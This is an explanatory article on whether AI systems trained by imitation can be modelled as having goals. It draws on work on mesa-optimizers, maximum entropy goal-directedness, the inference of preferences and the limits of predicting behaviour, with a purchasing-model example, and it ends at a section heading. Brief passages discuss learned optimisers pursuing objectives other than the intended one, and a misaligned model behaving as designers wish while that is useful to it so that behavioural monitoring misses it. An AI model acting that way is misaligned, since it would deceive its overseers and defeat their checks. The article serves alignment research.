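# Whether AI systems trained by imitation, with no goal specified, can be modelled as having objectives

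## Models trained to copy human work, and the different things called their objective

Imitation training builds an AI system by having it predict what people write or do. Developers collect records of human behaviour, such as web pages, program code or recordings of people using a computer, and adjust a model until it predicts the next word or action in those records well. Researchers also call the method behaviour cloning when the model predicts actions. Large language models are first trained by imitation, and companies have begun to gather records of mouse movements and key presses to train models in the same way.

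Nobody gives the system a goal at any point in this training. People still describe the finished systems in terms of aims, saying that a chatbot "wants" to help or that a software agent "is trying" to book a flight. Researchers disagree about when such descriptions are accurate, and about where an objective could come from if nobody specified one. This matters in practice because knowing a system's goal, if it has one, helps predict what the system will do in situations its developers never tried. Part of the disagreement is verbal, since "objective" can mean several different things even for a single model.

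### How imitation training works

For example, a firm's buyers might have ordered factory parts through a purchasing program for some years. For each order, the program logged what the buyer saw on the screen (stock on hand, recent use, prices, delivery times, the date and the remaining budget) and what the buyer then ordered. To automate the work, the firm trains a model on this log. The buyers are the demonstrators, the people whose recorded actions the model learns to predict.

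Each entry in the log pairs a context with an action. Given a context, the model outputs a probability for every order it could place. The training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the order the buyer actually placed, and takes the negative of its logarithm. A probability close to 1 gives a penalty close to 0, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. The average over all N entries is the loss:

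loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(human action | context)

The program then shifts the model's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. The same formula applies to a language model, where the context is the text so far and the action is the next word or piece of a word.

Suppose that ten entries show an identical screen, and that the buyers ordered 100 units seven times and 200 units three times. A model that gives these orders probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives 0.99 to the more common order and 0.01 to the other has a loss of 1.39, because it is penalised heavily for the three orders it treated as nearly impossible. No other pair of probabilities gives a lower loss than 0.7 and 0.3, so the ideal imitator reproduces how often the buyers made each choice in each context. The first model's loss would still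 be 0.61 if the three larger orders had filled the warehouse with parts nobody used, because the loss depends only on the probabilities the model gave to the buyers' orders.

Imitation training specifies no goal in the sense that its formula scores only predictions and has no term for full shelves, low costs or any other state of the world that an order might bring about. The log does record consequences, since next week's screen shows next week's stock. But the buyer's order produced that stock level and the model's prediction had no effect on it, so training cannot score a prediction by its consequences. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model acts, and training makes actions more likely when they lead to higher reward. If the firm rewarded its model for every day without a shortage, the training would specify a desired state of the world.

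Once the firm puts the imitator to work, someone has to decide how to turn its probabilities into orders. The software can draw orders at random in proportion to their probabilities, or it can always choose the most likely order. If it always chooses the most likely, it will never order 200 units on that screen, although the buyers sometimes did. The model's own orders also start to affect which screens come next, and these may come to differ from any in the log. Researchers call a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it is used in later a distribution shift. Two models with the same loss on the log can behave quite differently after such a shift.

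### Predicting what people do at a computer

FDM-1, which a small San Francisco company released in February 2026, is a real system built on this pattern. It operates a computer from screen video. Its makers first had to solve a data problem, because the internet holds an enormous amount of screen video but the videos don't list the keys that the person pressed.

Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes the way around this. The company trained a labelling model on 40,000 hours of screen recordings that contractors had labelled with their actions. The model infers actions from the frames before and after them. If a "K" appears on the screen, someone probably pressed the K key. A copy command is harder to infer because it may leave no visible trace until the paste, so the model processes a whole stretch of video at once, including what comes later. The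 company then ran the labelling model over a corpus of 11 million hours and trained FDM-1 on part of the result.

FDM-1 itself receives only earlier frames and actions, and predicts the next action. Its possible outputs are key presses and releases, scrolls, and mouse movements, with the horizontal and vertical parts of each movement sorted into 49 bins that get wider as movements get larger. It produces no written reasoning before it acts, and the company did not build it on top of a language model. The loss is the one from the purchasing example, with video as the context, but most of the "human actions" are the labelling model's guesses, so training only roughly optimised FDM-1 to predict what the person did. In the company's tests, training on guessed labels beat training on contractors' labels for mouse work such as hitting targets, but progress on typing was slower, which the company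 attributes to noise in the guesses.

All the published results come from the company's own demonstrations and internal test suite. FDM-1 shaped a gear in the 3D-modelling program Blender. After further training on less than an hour of driving data, it steered a car around a block in San Francisco using arrow keys. It also found a bug in a mock banking app, which the company's caption attributes to "exploring as many unique states as possible". Read literally, this describes a goal that is not part of next-action prediction. The exploring might come from recordings of people testing software, or from the way engineers set up the demonstration. The company's test system can save the state of a virtual computer and restart from it thousands of times. If engineers keep the best of many attempts, some of the apparent purpose comes from their selection rather than from the model.

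The same account describes a small case of distribution shift. The training videos had no network delay, so a delay between screen and action would have put the model in a situation it had never seen in training. The engineers therefore cut the round trip to 11 milliseconds. In *A Brief Fundraising Update*, which announced $75 million in new funding, Standard Intelligence predicts that its models will go beyond matching the people in its recordings and reach superhuman performance on general computer tasks. It also says that current alignment techniques (methods for making a system behave as its designers intend) are insufficient to steer models that learn as well as people do.

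In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to log mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots in a set list of programs, according to The Next Web's *Meta is installing tracking software on employees’ computers to capture mouse movements*. Meta said its models needed real examples of how people use computers, and told staff they could help "by just doing their daily work". Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reported that staff could not opt out on company laptops, and that the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, foresaw agents that "primarily do the work" under employees' direction.

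More than 1,500 employees signed a petition against the programme, and Meta offered pauses of up to thirty minutes and let employees request an exemption, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. On 22 June Meta halted the recording because it turned out that anyone in the company could read sensitive staff data (date from The Next Web, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*, 2026). By mid-September the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta had indicated that taking part would be optional if it resumed. Meta had not said whether the data ever trained a model, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026).

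A language model trained only to imitate text is a base model. Most language models in public use have had further training. Developers usually put a base model through post-training, often by reinforcement learning, to turn it into an assistant or agent. OpenAI describes one of the two main kinds of alignment training in practical use as part of "goal-oriented reinforcement learning", in which another AI usually evaluates the model's actions. Developers tend to train agents that operate computers in a similar way. In *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* (2026), an account of joint work with a contracting-software firm, OpenAI says it wants its models to carry out multi-step business tasks and verify that the result meets the original requirements. Such requirements specify an outcome, so "no explicit goal" strictly describes only base models and pure action predictors. In a post-trained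 assistant, an apparent goal might come from the imitation, the later training, or both.

### Five things called the purchasing model's objective

The purchasing model is a pure action predictor, which makes it a clear case. The buyers' incentives help show what could be called its objective. A shortage stops the factory line and brings the buyer an angry call, whereas surplus stock has no personal consequences for the buyer, so buyers order generously. They also order more every December, because management cuts the next year's budget if money is left over.

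| Term | Meaning | In the purchasing example |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | The quantity that the training procedure optimises | A low average loss on the buyers' logged orders |
| Intended goal | What the designers want the finished system to do or bring about | Parts on hand when the factory needs them, at low total cost |
| Demonstrators' goals | What the people in the record were after | No shortages; no budget left over in December |
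| Goal in the prompt | An aim that a user writes into the context | "Keep stock below thirty days' supply" |
| Learned objective | The goal that best explains what the trained model does, including in situations unlike its training | Unknown until someone investigates, and possibly nothing worth the name |

A model with very low loss will place oversized orders in December because the buyers did. Training has worked as designed, but the firm still does not get what it wanted. Better prediction would only make the model copy the December spending more closely.

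The sentence about thirty days' supply states a goal, but the model uses it only as context for predicting orders. If buyers in the log followed similar notes from managers, the model will tend to predict orders that follow them. If the buyers routinely ignored such notes, an accurate imitator will ignore them too. If the log has no such notes, there is little basis for predicting how the sentence will affect the model's orders.

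The learned objective is the hardest of these to establish, since nobody wrote it down. Suppose the firm lets departments keep their unspent money, and the purchasing screen now displays the new rule. Buyers who only wanted to protect next year's budget would stop their December spending. If the model's orders also fall back to normal, that is some evidence that it learned an objective like the buyers' own. This would be an inherited goal, meaning one that comes from the demonstrators' goals. If the large orders continue, the model might be pursuing an empty budget for its own sake, or it might have learned only an association between December and large orders, with no goal. All three models would have matched the old log. Testing the model on a December in which the budget is already spent could help, since large orders then would fit the association better than a goal of using up the money.

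### Where the distinctions come from

Much of the vocabulary for these distinctions comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which separates what a system is optimised to do from what, if anything, the system itself optimises for. In the paper's example, a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a human designer searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

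"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal workings, and can't be determined from its behaviour alone. The training procedure is one optimiser, which the paper calls the base optimizer, and its criterion is the base objective (the training objective, in the terms used here). The model that training produces may sometimes run a search of this kind too. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", and its internal criterion the mesa-objective. A plainer name for a mesa-optimizer is a learned optimiser.

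They also define a behavioral objective, which is what a system's behaviour appears to optimise. Formally, it is the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a technique for inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, would recover. "Learned objective", as defined in the table, is closest to this notion. It explains the model's behaviour but leaves open whether the model searches internally, so a model could have a learned objective without being a learned optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues assume that internal search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but they concede in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

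Their maze example shows most clearly why the base objective and the mesa-objective might differ. Training rewards an agent for reaching doors, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. The agent therefore earns the same reward there whether its objective is to reach a door or to reach something red. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects, it might head for the doors, or it might navigate just as competently to the red objects. The authors call a mismatch between the base objective and the mesa-objective a failure of inner alignment, and a mismatch between the base objective and what the programmers intended a failure of outer alignment.

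Both kinds of mismatch can produce the same December order. While the old budget rule holds, a model that overspends in December is predicting its buyers correctly. This is an outer failure, because the training objective doesn't match the firm's intention. After the rule changes, a model that keeps overspending when real buyers would have stopped no longer predicts buyers well, although it matched them on the log. In the paper's terms, this is an inner failure only if the model is a learned optimiser. If the model has merely learned a habit of overspending in December, it is an ordinary failure to generalise.

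The paper also notes that once training is over, the model's output no longer depends on the base objective. The purchasing model does not use the loss when it places an order, so the fact that training lowered prediction error is not by itself a reason to think the finished model aims at accurate prediction.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" is mainly about reinforcement learning, though it allows that learned optimisation might in principle arise in any sufficiently expressive learned system. The paper describes itself as speculative, and says it would be hard to tell whether a given network is a mesa-optimizer, because researchers can see little of what goes on inside networks and have no general, precise definition of an optimiser. It also acknowledges a problem with the behavioral objective, which is that arguably everything has one, even a brick. A bottle cap perfectly optimises the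 objective of behaving like a bottle cap, and the purchasing model perfectly optimises the objective of placing whatever orders it places. That description of the model can never be wrong, and it doesn't help the firm predict what the model will order next December.

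## When it is justified to say that a system has an objective

For any system, it is easy to construct an objective that fits perfectly, like the bottle cap's. For the purchasing model, we can list the screens it saw and the orders it placed, and write a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each choice or outcome, higher for better ones) that gives 1 to exactly those orders and 0 to every other. Such a function exists for every possible behaviour, so saying that a system maximises something does not rule out any behaviour.

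The same problem arises with systems that behave randomly. Suppose the model orders 100 units on 70% of its visits to a screen and 200 units on the other 30%. If the two orders have utilities of ln 0.7 and ln 0.3, and the model picks each order with a probability proportional to the exponential of that order's utility, the utilities again fit the behaviour exactly.

Every deterministic system scores the maximum for goal-directedness with respect to its own actions. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, observe that any measure of goal-directedness needs a way to exclude this trivial result. A researcher can penalise complicated utility functions, or let the utility function depend only on states of the world and not on the system's actions. The second option matters for language models, because asking how goal-directed a chatbot is towards the text it writes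 would not be very informative. An informative goal would concern something the text brings about, such as a booked flight.

### Dennett's test

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's influential account, as MacDermott and colleagues summarise it, people may ascribe goals and other mental states to a system when doing so is useful for predicting its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) illustrates the idea with a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps people anticipate how bears might act as the climate changes, whatever goes on inside the bear.

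Someone who takes what Dennett called the intentional stance predicts a system's behaviour by attributing goals to it. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts from what a thing is made of, and someone who takes the design stance predicts from what it is built to do. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes the intentional stance as a level of explanation for systems too complex for a physical or design account. A forum post, *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, argues that the design stance is enough for hammers and ordinary computer programs but not for language models, because their outputs are in practice indistinguishable from a person's. This resemblance is weak evidence that a model trained by imitation has a goal, since the model was trained to match human output and would resemble it whether or not it pursued anything. Under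 Dennett's test, attributing a goal to the model is justified if doing so improves predictions of its behaviour.

A fair comparison includes the length of the goal's description. Suppose that a buyer chooses between two suppliers on each of 1,000 screens, and that exactly one of the two would deliver before the shelf is empty. Call timely delivery goal U, and suppose the buyer's choice serves U 90% of the time. Someone who has the screens but no theory of the buyer needs 1,000 bits to record the choices. Someone who knows about U needs only about 469 bits, because they only have to record which choices are exceptions. Attributing U to the buyer is therefore worthwhile if U, together with a method for working out which supplier serves it, takes fewer than 531 bits to state. The trivial utility function predicts every choice correctly, but stating it means listing all 1,000 choices, so it saves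 no bits.

A goal must also predict behaviour better than other short descriptions do. "It places large orders in December" is about as short as "it protects next year's budget", and the two predict the old log equally well. Until a change such as the new budget rule makes their predictions differ, the log gives no reason to prefer the goal.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's test into a number, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better an observer predicts a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a utility function U than by guessing at random:

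MEG_U(π) = max over π′ in Π_U of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

Here π is the system's policy, which gives the probability of each decision in each situation. D stands for a decision, Pa_D for the information available at that point, and |dom(D)| for the number of options. E_π is an average over the situations and decisions that occur when the system follows π. Π_U is a set of model policies for pursuing U. For each level of average utility that a policy could reach, the set contains the most random policy that reaches it. Since the set covers every level of skill, an incompetent system can still count as goal-directed.

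For a single decision, these model policies choose option d in situation s with probability

P(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

The number β measures how reliably the policy picks better options. At β = 0 the policy chooses at random, and when β is large, it chooses the best option almost every time.

For the buyer with two suppliers, let U be 1 for timely delivery and 0 otherwise. The model policy that predicts best gives the timely supplier a probability of 0.9, which requires β = ln 9, or about 2.20. Its average log-probability is 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 = −0.325, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.693 for coin tossing. The buyer's score is the difference, 0.368 nats per choice (a nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm). If 18 of 20 choices go to the timely supplier, that record is about 1,570 times as probable under the goal model as under coin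 tossing.

| Share of choices that serve U | Best-fitting β | MEG per choice, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.37 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 10% | −2.20 | 0.37 |

In the last row, a buyer who picks the late supplier nine times in ten gets the same score as one who picks the timely supplier nine times in ten, because a negative β predicts the first buyer's choices as well as a positive β predicts the second's. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a performance on U is an accident. They note that one could instead make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

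MEG is always zero for a utility function that the system's decisions cannot affect. During imitation training, the training program scores the purchasing model's predictions against the log. These predictions do not change stock levels, so the model's MEG with respect to full shelves is zero. Once the firm connects the same model to its ordering system, the score can become positive without any change to the model, because MEG describes a system in a particular environment.

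An ideal imitator of the buyer also scores 0.368 on the buyer's screens, because the score depends only on how often each situation occurs and how probable each choice is in it, and the two match on both. The buyer may have checked the delivery dates with an angry call from the factory floor in mind, while the imitator may have stored a pattern of screens and orders. No behavioural score could distinguish a copied pattern from a pursued goal on those inputs, because the buyer and the imitator behave the same way on them.

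Even a program that always orders from supplier A can get the same score. If A happens to be the timely supplier on 90% of the screens, the program scores 0.368 with respect to timely delivery without using the delivery dates. MEG compares the goal only with uniform guessing, while Dennett's test also requires comparing it with rival explanations such as "it always picks A". An investigator could distinguish the two explanations by making supplier B the faster one and checking whether the program switches to B.

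MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour only in the situations the system encounters. They suggest that changing those situations might separate true goals, which would keep predicting well, from spurious ones, but leave this to future work. They warn that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. An imitator that differs only slightly from its demonstrators could therefore get a quite different score once in use.

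When the goal is unknown, the method searches a class of utility functions for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. In one experiment, the researchers used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge, and computed the best policy for reaching a goal region of one to four squares. As a larger region made the task easier, MEG with respect to the true reward fell, because doing well took less deliberate steering. MEG with respect to the best-fitting utility function stayed higher. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that rewarded only those squares explained it better than the true reward did. The goal that best explains a system's behaviour can therefore be narrower than the goal it was optimised for.

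Computing MEG requires running various policies in the environment, so a log of behaviour alone is not enough. The computation may also be intractable for large problems, and the published experiments involve only small grids.

### One behaviour, many pairs of planner and reward

MEG assumes that a system's wants are linked to its behaviour by a fixed formula, under which it picks better options more often. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what an observer can infer about a system's preferences without knowing this link. They had human preferences in mind, so their result applies to the buyers as well as to the model that copies them.

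"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" models an agent as a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The behaviour is the policy π = p(R). The paper assumes that the observer knows how the environment works and what the agent does in every possible state, so further watching would add nothing. Even then, any reward function is compatible with the behaviour, given a suitable planner.

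Suppose a buyer orders when the shelf is nearly empty and waits when it is full. Let R assign 1 to each of these actions and 0 to the alternative.

| Planner and reward | Reward for what the buyer does | Reward for the alternative | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner, R | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational planner, −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
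| Fixed rule, no reward | 0 | 0 | Ignores the reward and applies a stored rule |

All three readings predict the same orders in both states. On the anti-rational reading, the buyer wants empty shelves and unneeded deliveries but always does the opposite of what would achieve this. Nobody would seriously describe a buyer this way, but we could not rule it out by observing the buyer's actions.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest account does not pick out the right planner and reward. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Applying the planner to the reward must produce the policy, so no pair that fits can be much shorter than the policy. But a few extra instructions turn the policy into the fixed rule with no reward, or into a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever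 the policy does. These empty accounts are therefore about as short as any account can be. The anti-rational reading adds only two minus signs to the rational one, so simplicity cannot separate those either.

A penalty on complicated utility functions rules out one that lists 1,000 choices one by one, but not one that refers to a short program and assigns a utility of 1 to whatever the program outputs.

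The account that people would find reasonable is probably longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify how biased a person is and in what circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments in which the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. To capture human judgements about rationality, the account must also include choices on which cultures and even individuals disagree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this qualitatively and present it as a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, and they admit that the result fails in some contrived languages.

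The competing pairs agree about every action in every state, so someone who knew the whole policy could predict the buyer perfectly without choosing between them. The choice matters when something changes only the planner or only the reward. If training made the anti-rational planner more competent, it would start causing the shortages its reward favours, whereas a more competent rational planner would prevent more of them. The choice also matters to anyone who wants to help the buyer, because they need to know which outcomes the buyer would welcome.

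Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about what others want and when they make mistakes. For example, assuming that a buyer is more often right than wrong about how to get what he wants rules out the anti-rational reading. This assumption is harder to defend for a model that imitates the buyer, because training rewarded the model only for prediction. The best support for it is indirect and comes from the competence of the buyers in the log.

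### Predicting a system whose goal is known

In practice nobody observes a system in every state, so we have to predict what it will do in new ones. Bellot and colleagues proved limits on how well an observer can predict this behaviour, even when the observer knows the agent's utility function. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility according to a world model, its internal picture of what causes what. They also assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that its world model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees the agent's decisions and their results but not the world model.

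Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that blood pressure also influences. The AI has learned exactly how well each treatment works on its training patients. Doctors then want to use it for patients who take a second drug that holds blood pressure at a certain level. Bellot and colleagues built two world models that match the training data equally well but make different predictions about these new patients.

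| | Good outcomes in training | With the second drug, world model 1 | With the second drug, world model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 0 | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Treatment 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with either world model prefers treatment 1 for its training patients. With the second drug, an AI with world model 1 still prefers treatment 1, but one with world model 2 switches to treatment 0. The training data can't distinguish between the two world models because only two patients in five had the relevant blood pressure naturally. The second drug causes it in the other three, and no record shows how they would respond.

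One of their theorems states exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. In the medical example, the observer could be sure that the AI will not choose treatment 0 only if

P₁(level, good outcome) + P₀(level, bad outcome) > 1

Here P₁ and P₀ are the shares of all training patients who had that blood pressure and the given outcome, under treatments 1 and 0. The sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the AI might choose either treatment. Since only 40% of the patients had that blood pressure, the sum could not have passed 0.8 whatever the outcomes had been. So past behaviour supports a firm prediction only about conditions that were already common.

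If the observer and the AI know that some part of the environment will change but not how, the observer cannot rule out any choice, whatever the data. The same is true if the AI pursues a proxy for the intended goal and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related. If the proxy is known to agree with the intended measure in at least 90% of the cases that are good by that measure, the observer has some information, but in the medical example it is still too little to rule out either treatment.

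Some intentions cannot be inferred from behaviour. Bellot and colleagues consider a standard by which an AI intends to be fair to a person if it expects the same utility as it would if that person belonged to a different group. They prove that no record of an AI's behaviour could show that it intends to be unfair in this sense, or even that it is close to being fair.

These are worst-case results because they allow for every world model that fits the data. An observer with good reason to exclude some of those models can predict more. Watching the agent in several environments also helps, as does knowing which variables influence which. But the assumptions may not hold for an imitator. Bellot and colleagues say that grounding might be reasonable for an AI trained by reinforcement learning in the environment in question. The purchasing model never learned from the results of its own orders,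 and the firm is still trying to find out whether it maximises anything according to a world model. A budget rule that appears nowhere in the log is also an extremely uncommon condition.

### What a goal attribution is about

Researchers who accept this mathematics still disagree about what a successful attribution of an objective means. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score such as MEG measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of that system.

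Much of the critics' case rests on how finely people specify goals. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. It might want to eat now or to claim the cheese for later. Each description defines a different utility function, and many of these functions fit the same run. Critics also object that MEG models a single agent in a world where nobody responds to it. If two mice watch each other and compete for the cheese, each mouse's decision depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable. The same objection applies to real AI systems, which work among people and other AI systems.

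Another of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples is less convincing. They say that in a grid with no cheese, wandering at random looks the same as pursuing cheese, so every behaviour counts as maximally goal-directed. MEG gives every behaviour there a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply, correctly, that zero is also the highest score available. But MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as the amount of evidence for goal-directedness. A grid with no cheese provides none, and they say explicitly that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

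Defenders of measurement have a stronger reply to the general charge. Once researchers fix the environment, the decisions and the variables that a goal may depend on, anyone who computes MEG correctly gets the same value. That value depends on the researchers' choices, but it is not a matter of opinion. Researchers can also test finer descriptions against each other. If they replace the cheese with something else yellow, "wants cheese" and "wants something yellow" predict different runs. Rajcic and Søgaard can answer that somebody still has to choose the variables, and that several attributions may each predict well in their own context. They don't reject the measures as tools, but they want researchers to state their modelling assumptions openly, and would rather study how goal-directed behaviour arises in realistic simulations of many agents.

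Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind start from a similar test but draw a stronger conclusion. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it does. On this view, if attributing a desire to a system explains its behaviour well, the attribution is true, because there is nothing more to having a desire. Lederman and Mahowald add that the view allows very simple creatures to have desires and doesn't require consciousness, sentience or intelligence. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) also address when goal attributions to language models are warranted.

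Critics can object that interpretationism attributes desires too easily, since some hypothesis about desires fits any behaviour. The best answer is that a desire must explain the behaviour well, which takes more than fitting it. The trivial utility function fits perfectly but explains nothing, and "the brick wants to lie still" adds nothing to a physical account of the brick. A perfect copy of the buyer is a harder case. If a wish to avoid shortages explains the buyer's orders well, it also explains the copy's orders on the same screens. An interpretationist then has to say either that both have the wish or that "it copies the buyer" explains the copy better. But to work out what the copy will do from the second explanation, an observer still has to know what the buyer wants.

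Other philosophers want evidence from inside the system. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions by examining both their internal representations and their dispositions to act. They survey several philosophical theories of what makes an internal state represent something, and argue, partly from research on model internals, that language models meet key conditions of each. By contrast, Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) from two premises, one of which is that language models cannot plausibly have the kinds of intentions that would give their words literal meaning.

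Part of the reason to look inside a system is that its behaviour is limited evidence of its objective. Rational and anti-rational planners produce identical actions, but they might compute them differently. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) add that lack of ability can look like lack of a goal. They had a language model navigate grids to a goal square, and it chose optimal moves less often as the grids became larger and had more walls, although its task stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues (2025) handle this problem by first measuring a model's relevant abilities, then judging its goal-directedness relative to them. Arghal and colleagues also point out that a system whose goal differs from its designers' might behave as they wish while that is useful to it, and that behavioural monitoring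 alone might miss this.

One test shows that a small departure from the goal can be hard to interpret. The grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The model may have learned to value keys, or it may have learned from text about games and puzzles that people usually collect them, and the counts are consistent with either explanation.

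Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that examining a system's internals will settle whether it has a goal. Different systems, or even parts of one system, may implement the same goal in entirely different ways, so a probe trained on some examples may not work on others. A goal may also lie partly outside the system. A mouse with no internal state for cheese might search for something yellow and still find cheese every time, because everything yellow in its grid is cheese. They also trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is limited evidence against probing, because the networks were tiny and the classifiers used only raw weights, while most probes of language models use the model's activity as it processes an input.

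Supporters of the internal approach can accept that goals take many forms and still look for one of those forms in a given model. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research on mice that found brain activity tracking progress through a task, with no separate representation of the goal. They treat this as a problem for attempts to find goals inside a system, but it could equally suggest that researchers should look for representations of progress as well as of an end state.

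Suppose the firm changes its budget rule, the model's December orders fall, and nobody can find an internal state that tracks the budget. An interpretationist could say that the model wants to protect the budget, if this explains its orders better than any rival account. Someone who requires a representation would not yet say so, and Rajcic and Søgaard would say that the description fits the model in this setting. All three expect the same orders next December under the same rule. They have different grounds for predicting what happens if the firm abolishes annual budgets, a change that no test has covered. Finding an internal state that tracks the budget and drives the orders would help with that prediction in a way that observing more Decembers under the same rule would not.

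## How predicting goal-directed people can produce goal-directed behaviour

Imitation training scores a model only on how well it predicts people's behaviour. Because people's goals affect their behaviour, a model that can infer a person's goals will usually predict that person better than one that can't. Models trained only to predict may therefore come to act like agents with goals.

### Working out what a buyer wants

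Suppose 70% of the firm's buyers try to cut costs, and they place a cheap order with probability 0.9. The other 30% try to use up their budget, and they place a cheap order with probability 0.2 and an expensive one with probability 0.8. The log doesn't record which kind of buyer is at the screen, but each screen lists that buyer's earlier orders.

An ideal predictor averages over the goals that the buyer might have:

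P(a | h) = Σ_g P(g | h) × P(a | g, h)

Here a is the next action, h is the history so far and g is a goal. Bayes' rule gives P(g | h), the probability of a goal given the history. This is the share of buyers with that goal, multiplied by the probability that such a buyer would have placed the orders in the history, and rescaled so that the probabilities of all goals add up to 1.

For a buyer with no history, the probability of a cheap order is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the buyer places an expensive order, the budget-spending goal has a weight of 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the cost-cutting goal has a weight of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the probability of the budget-spending goal rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77.

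| History | Probability of the budget-spending goal | Probability that the next order is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| No orders yet | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| One cheap order | 0.09 | 0.84 |
| One expensive order | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| Two expensive orders | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| Three expensive orders | 0.995 | 0.20 |

The ideal predictor has no fixed goal of its own. With no history, it behaves like neither kind of buyer. If the firm started a new session for every order, the predictor would look like a mildly thrifty buyer, though the log contains no such buyer. After three expensive orders, it behaves almost exactly like a budget spender.

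Using the history in this way lowers the loss. A model that ignores earlier orders and always gives the cheap order a probability of 0.69 has an average loss of 0.62. The ideal predictor's average loss falls to about 0.38 once the history is long enough to reveal the buyer's goal.

In such a small example, "goal" is only a label for two ordering habits, but it means more when it connects many kinds of decision. Suppose the log also covers software licences, temporary staff and repairs. A buyer who wants to use up the budget will probably renew licences early too, so a model can predict the renewals from the orders for parts. With 50 kinds of decision, a model could learn 1,225 separate correlations between pairs, or it could learn how each of the 50 depends on what the buyer wants. The second way involves fewer relationships and generalises better to unusual combinations of decisions. This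 is a reason to expect something like goal variables in models trained on very varied records, though it doesn't prove that any particular model has them.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested a formula of this kind on real language models. They filled the prompt with yes-or-no questions answered as a person with a certain outlook would answer them, then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in keeping with that outlook. As they added examples, this probability rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off, as the formula predicts. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the models' actual probabilities on data not used to fit it.

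In the purchasing example, every expensive order multiplies the odds of the budget-spending goal by eight, however many came before it. The real models departed from this ideal in one respect: each further example affected them less than the last. Their results also can't be checked against a correct answer. As *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) points out, calculating that answer would require knowing what probabilities a pretrained model gives to different characters at the start, and nobody does.

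### When the model's own orders join the history

In the training data, a person placed every order in the history. Once the firm connects the model to its ordering system, the history also includes the model's own orders, which the model uses as it would a buyer's.

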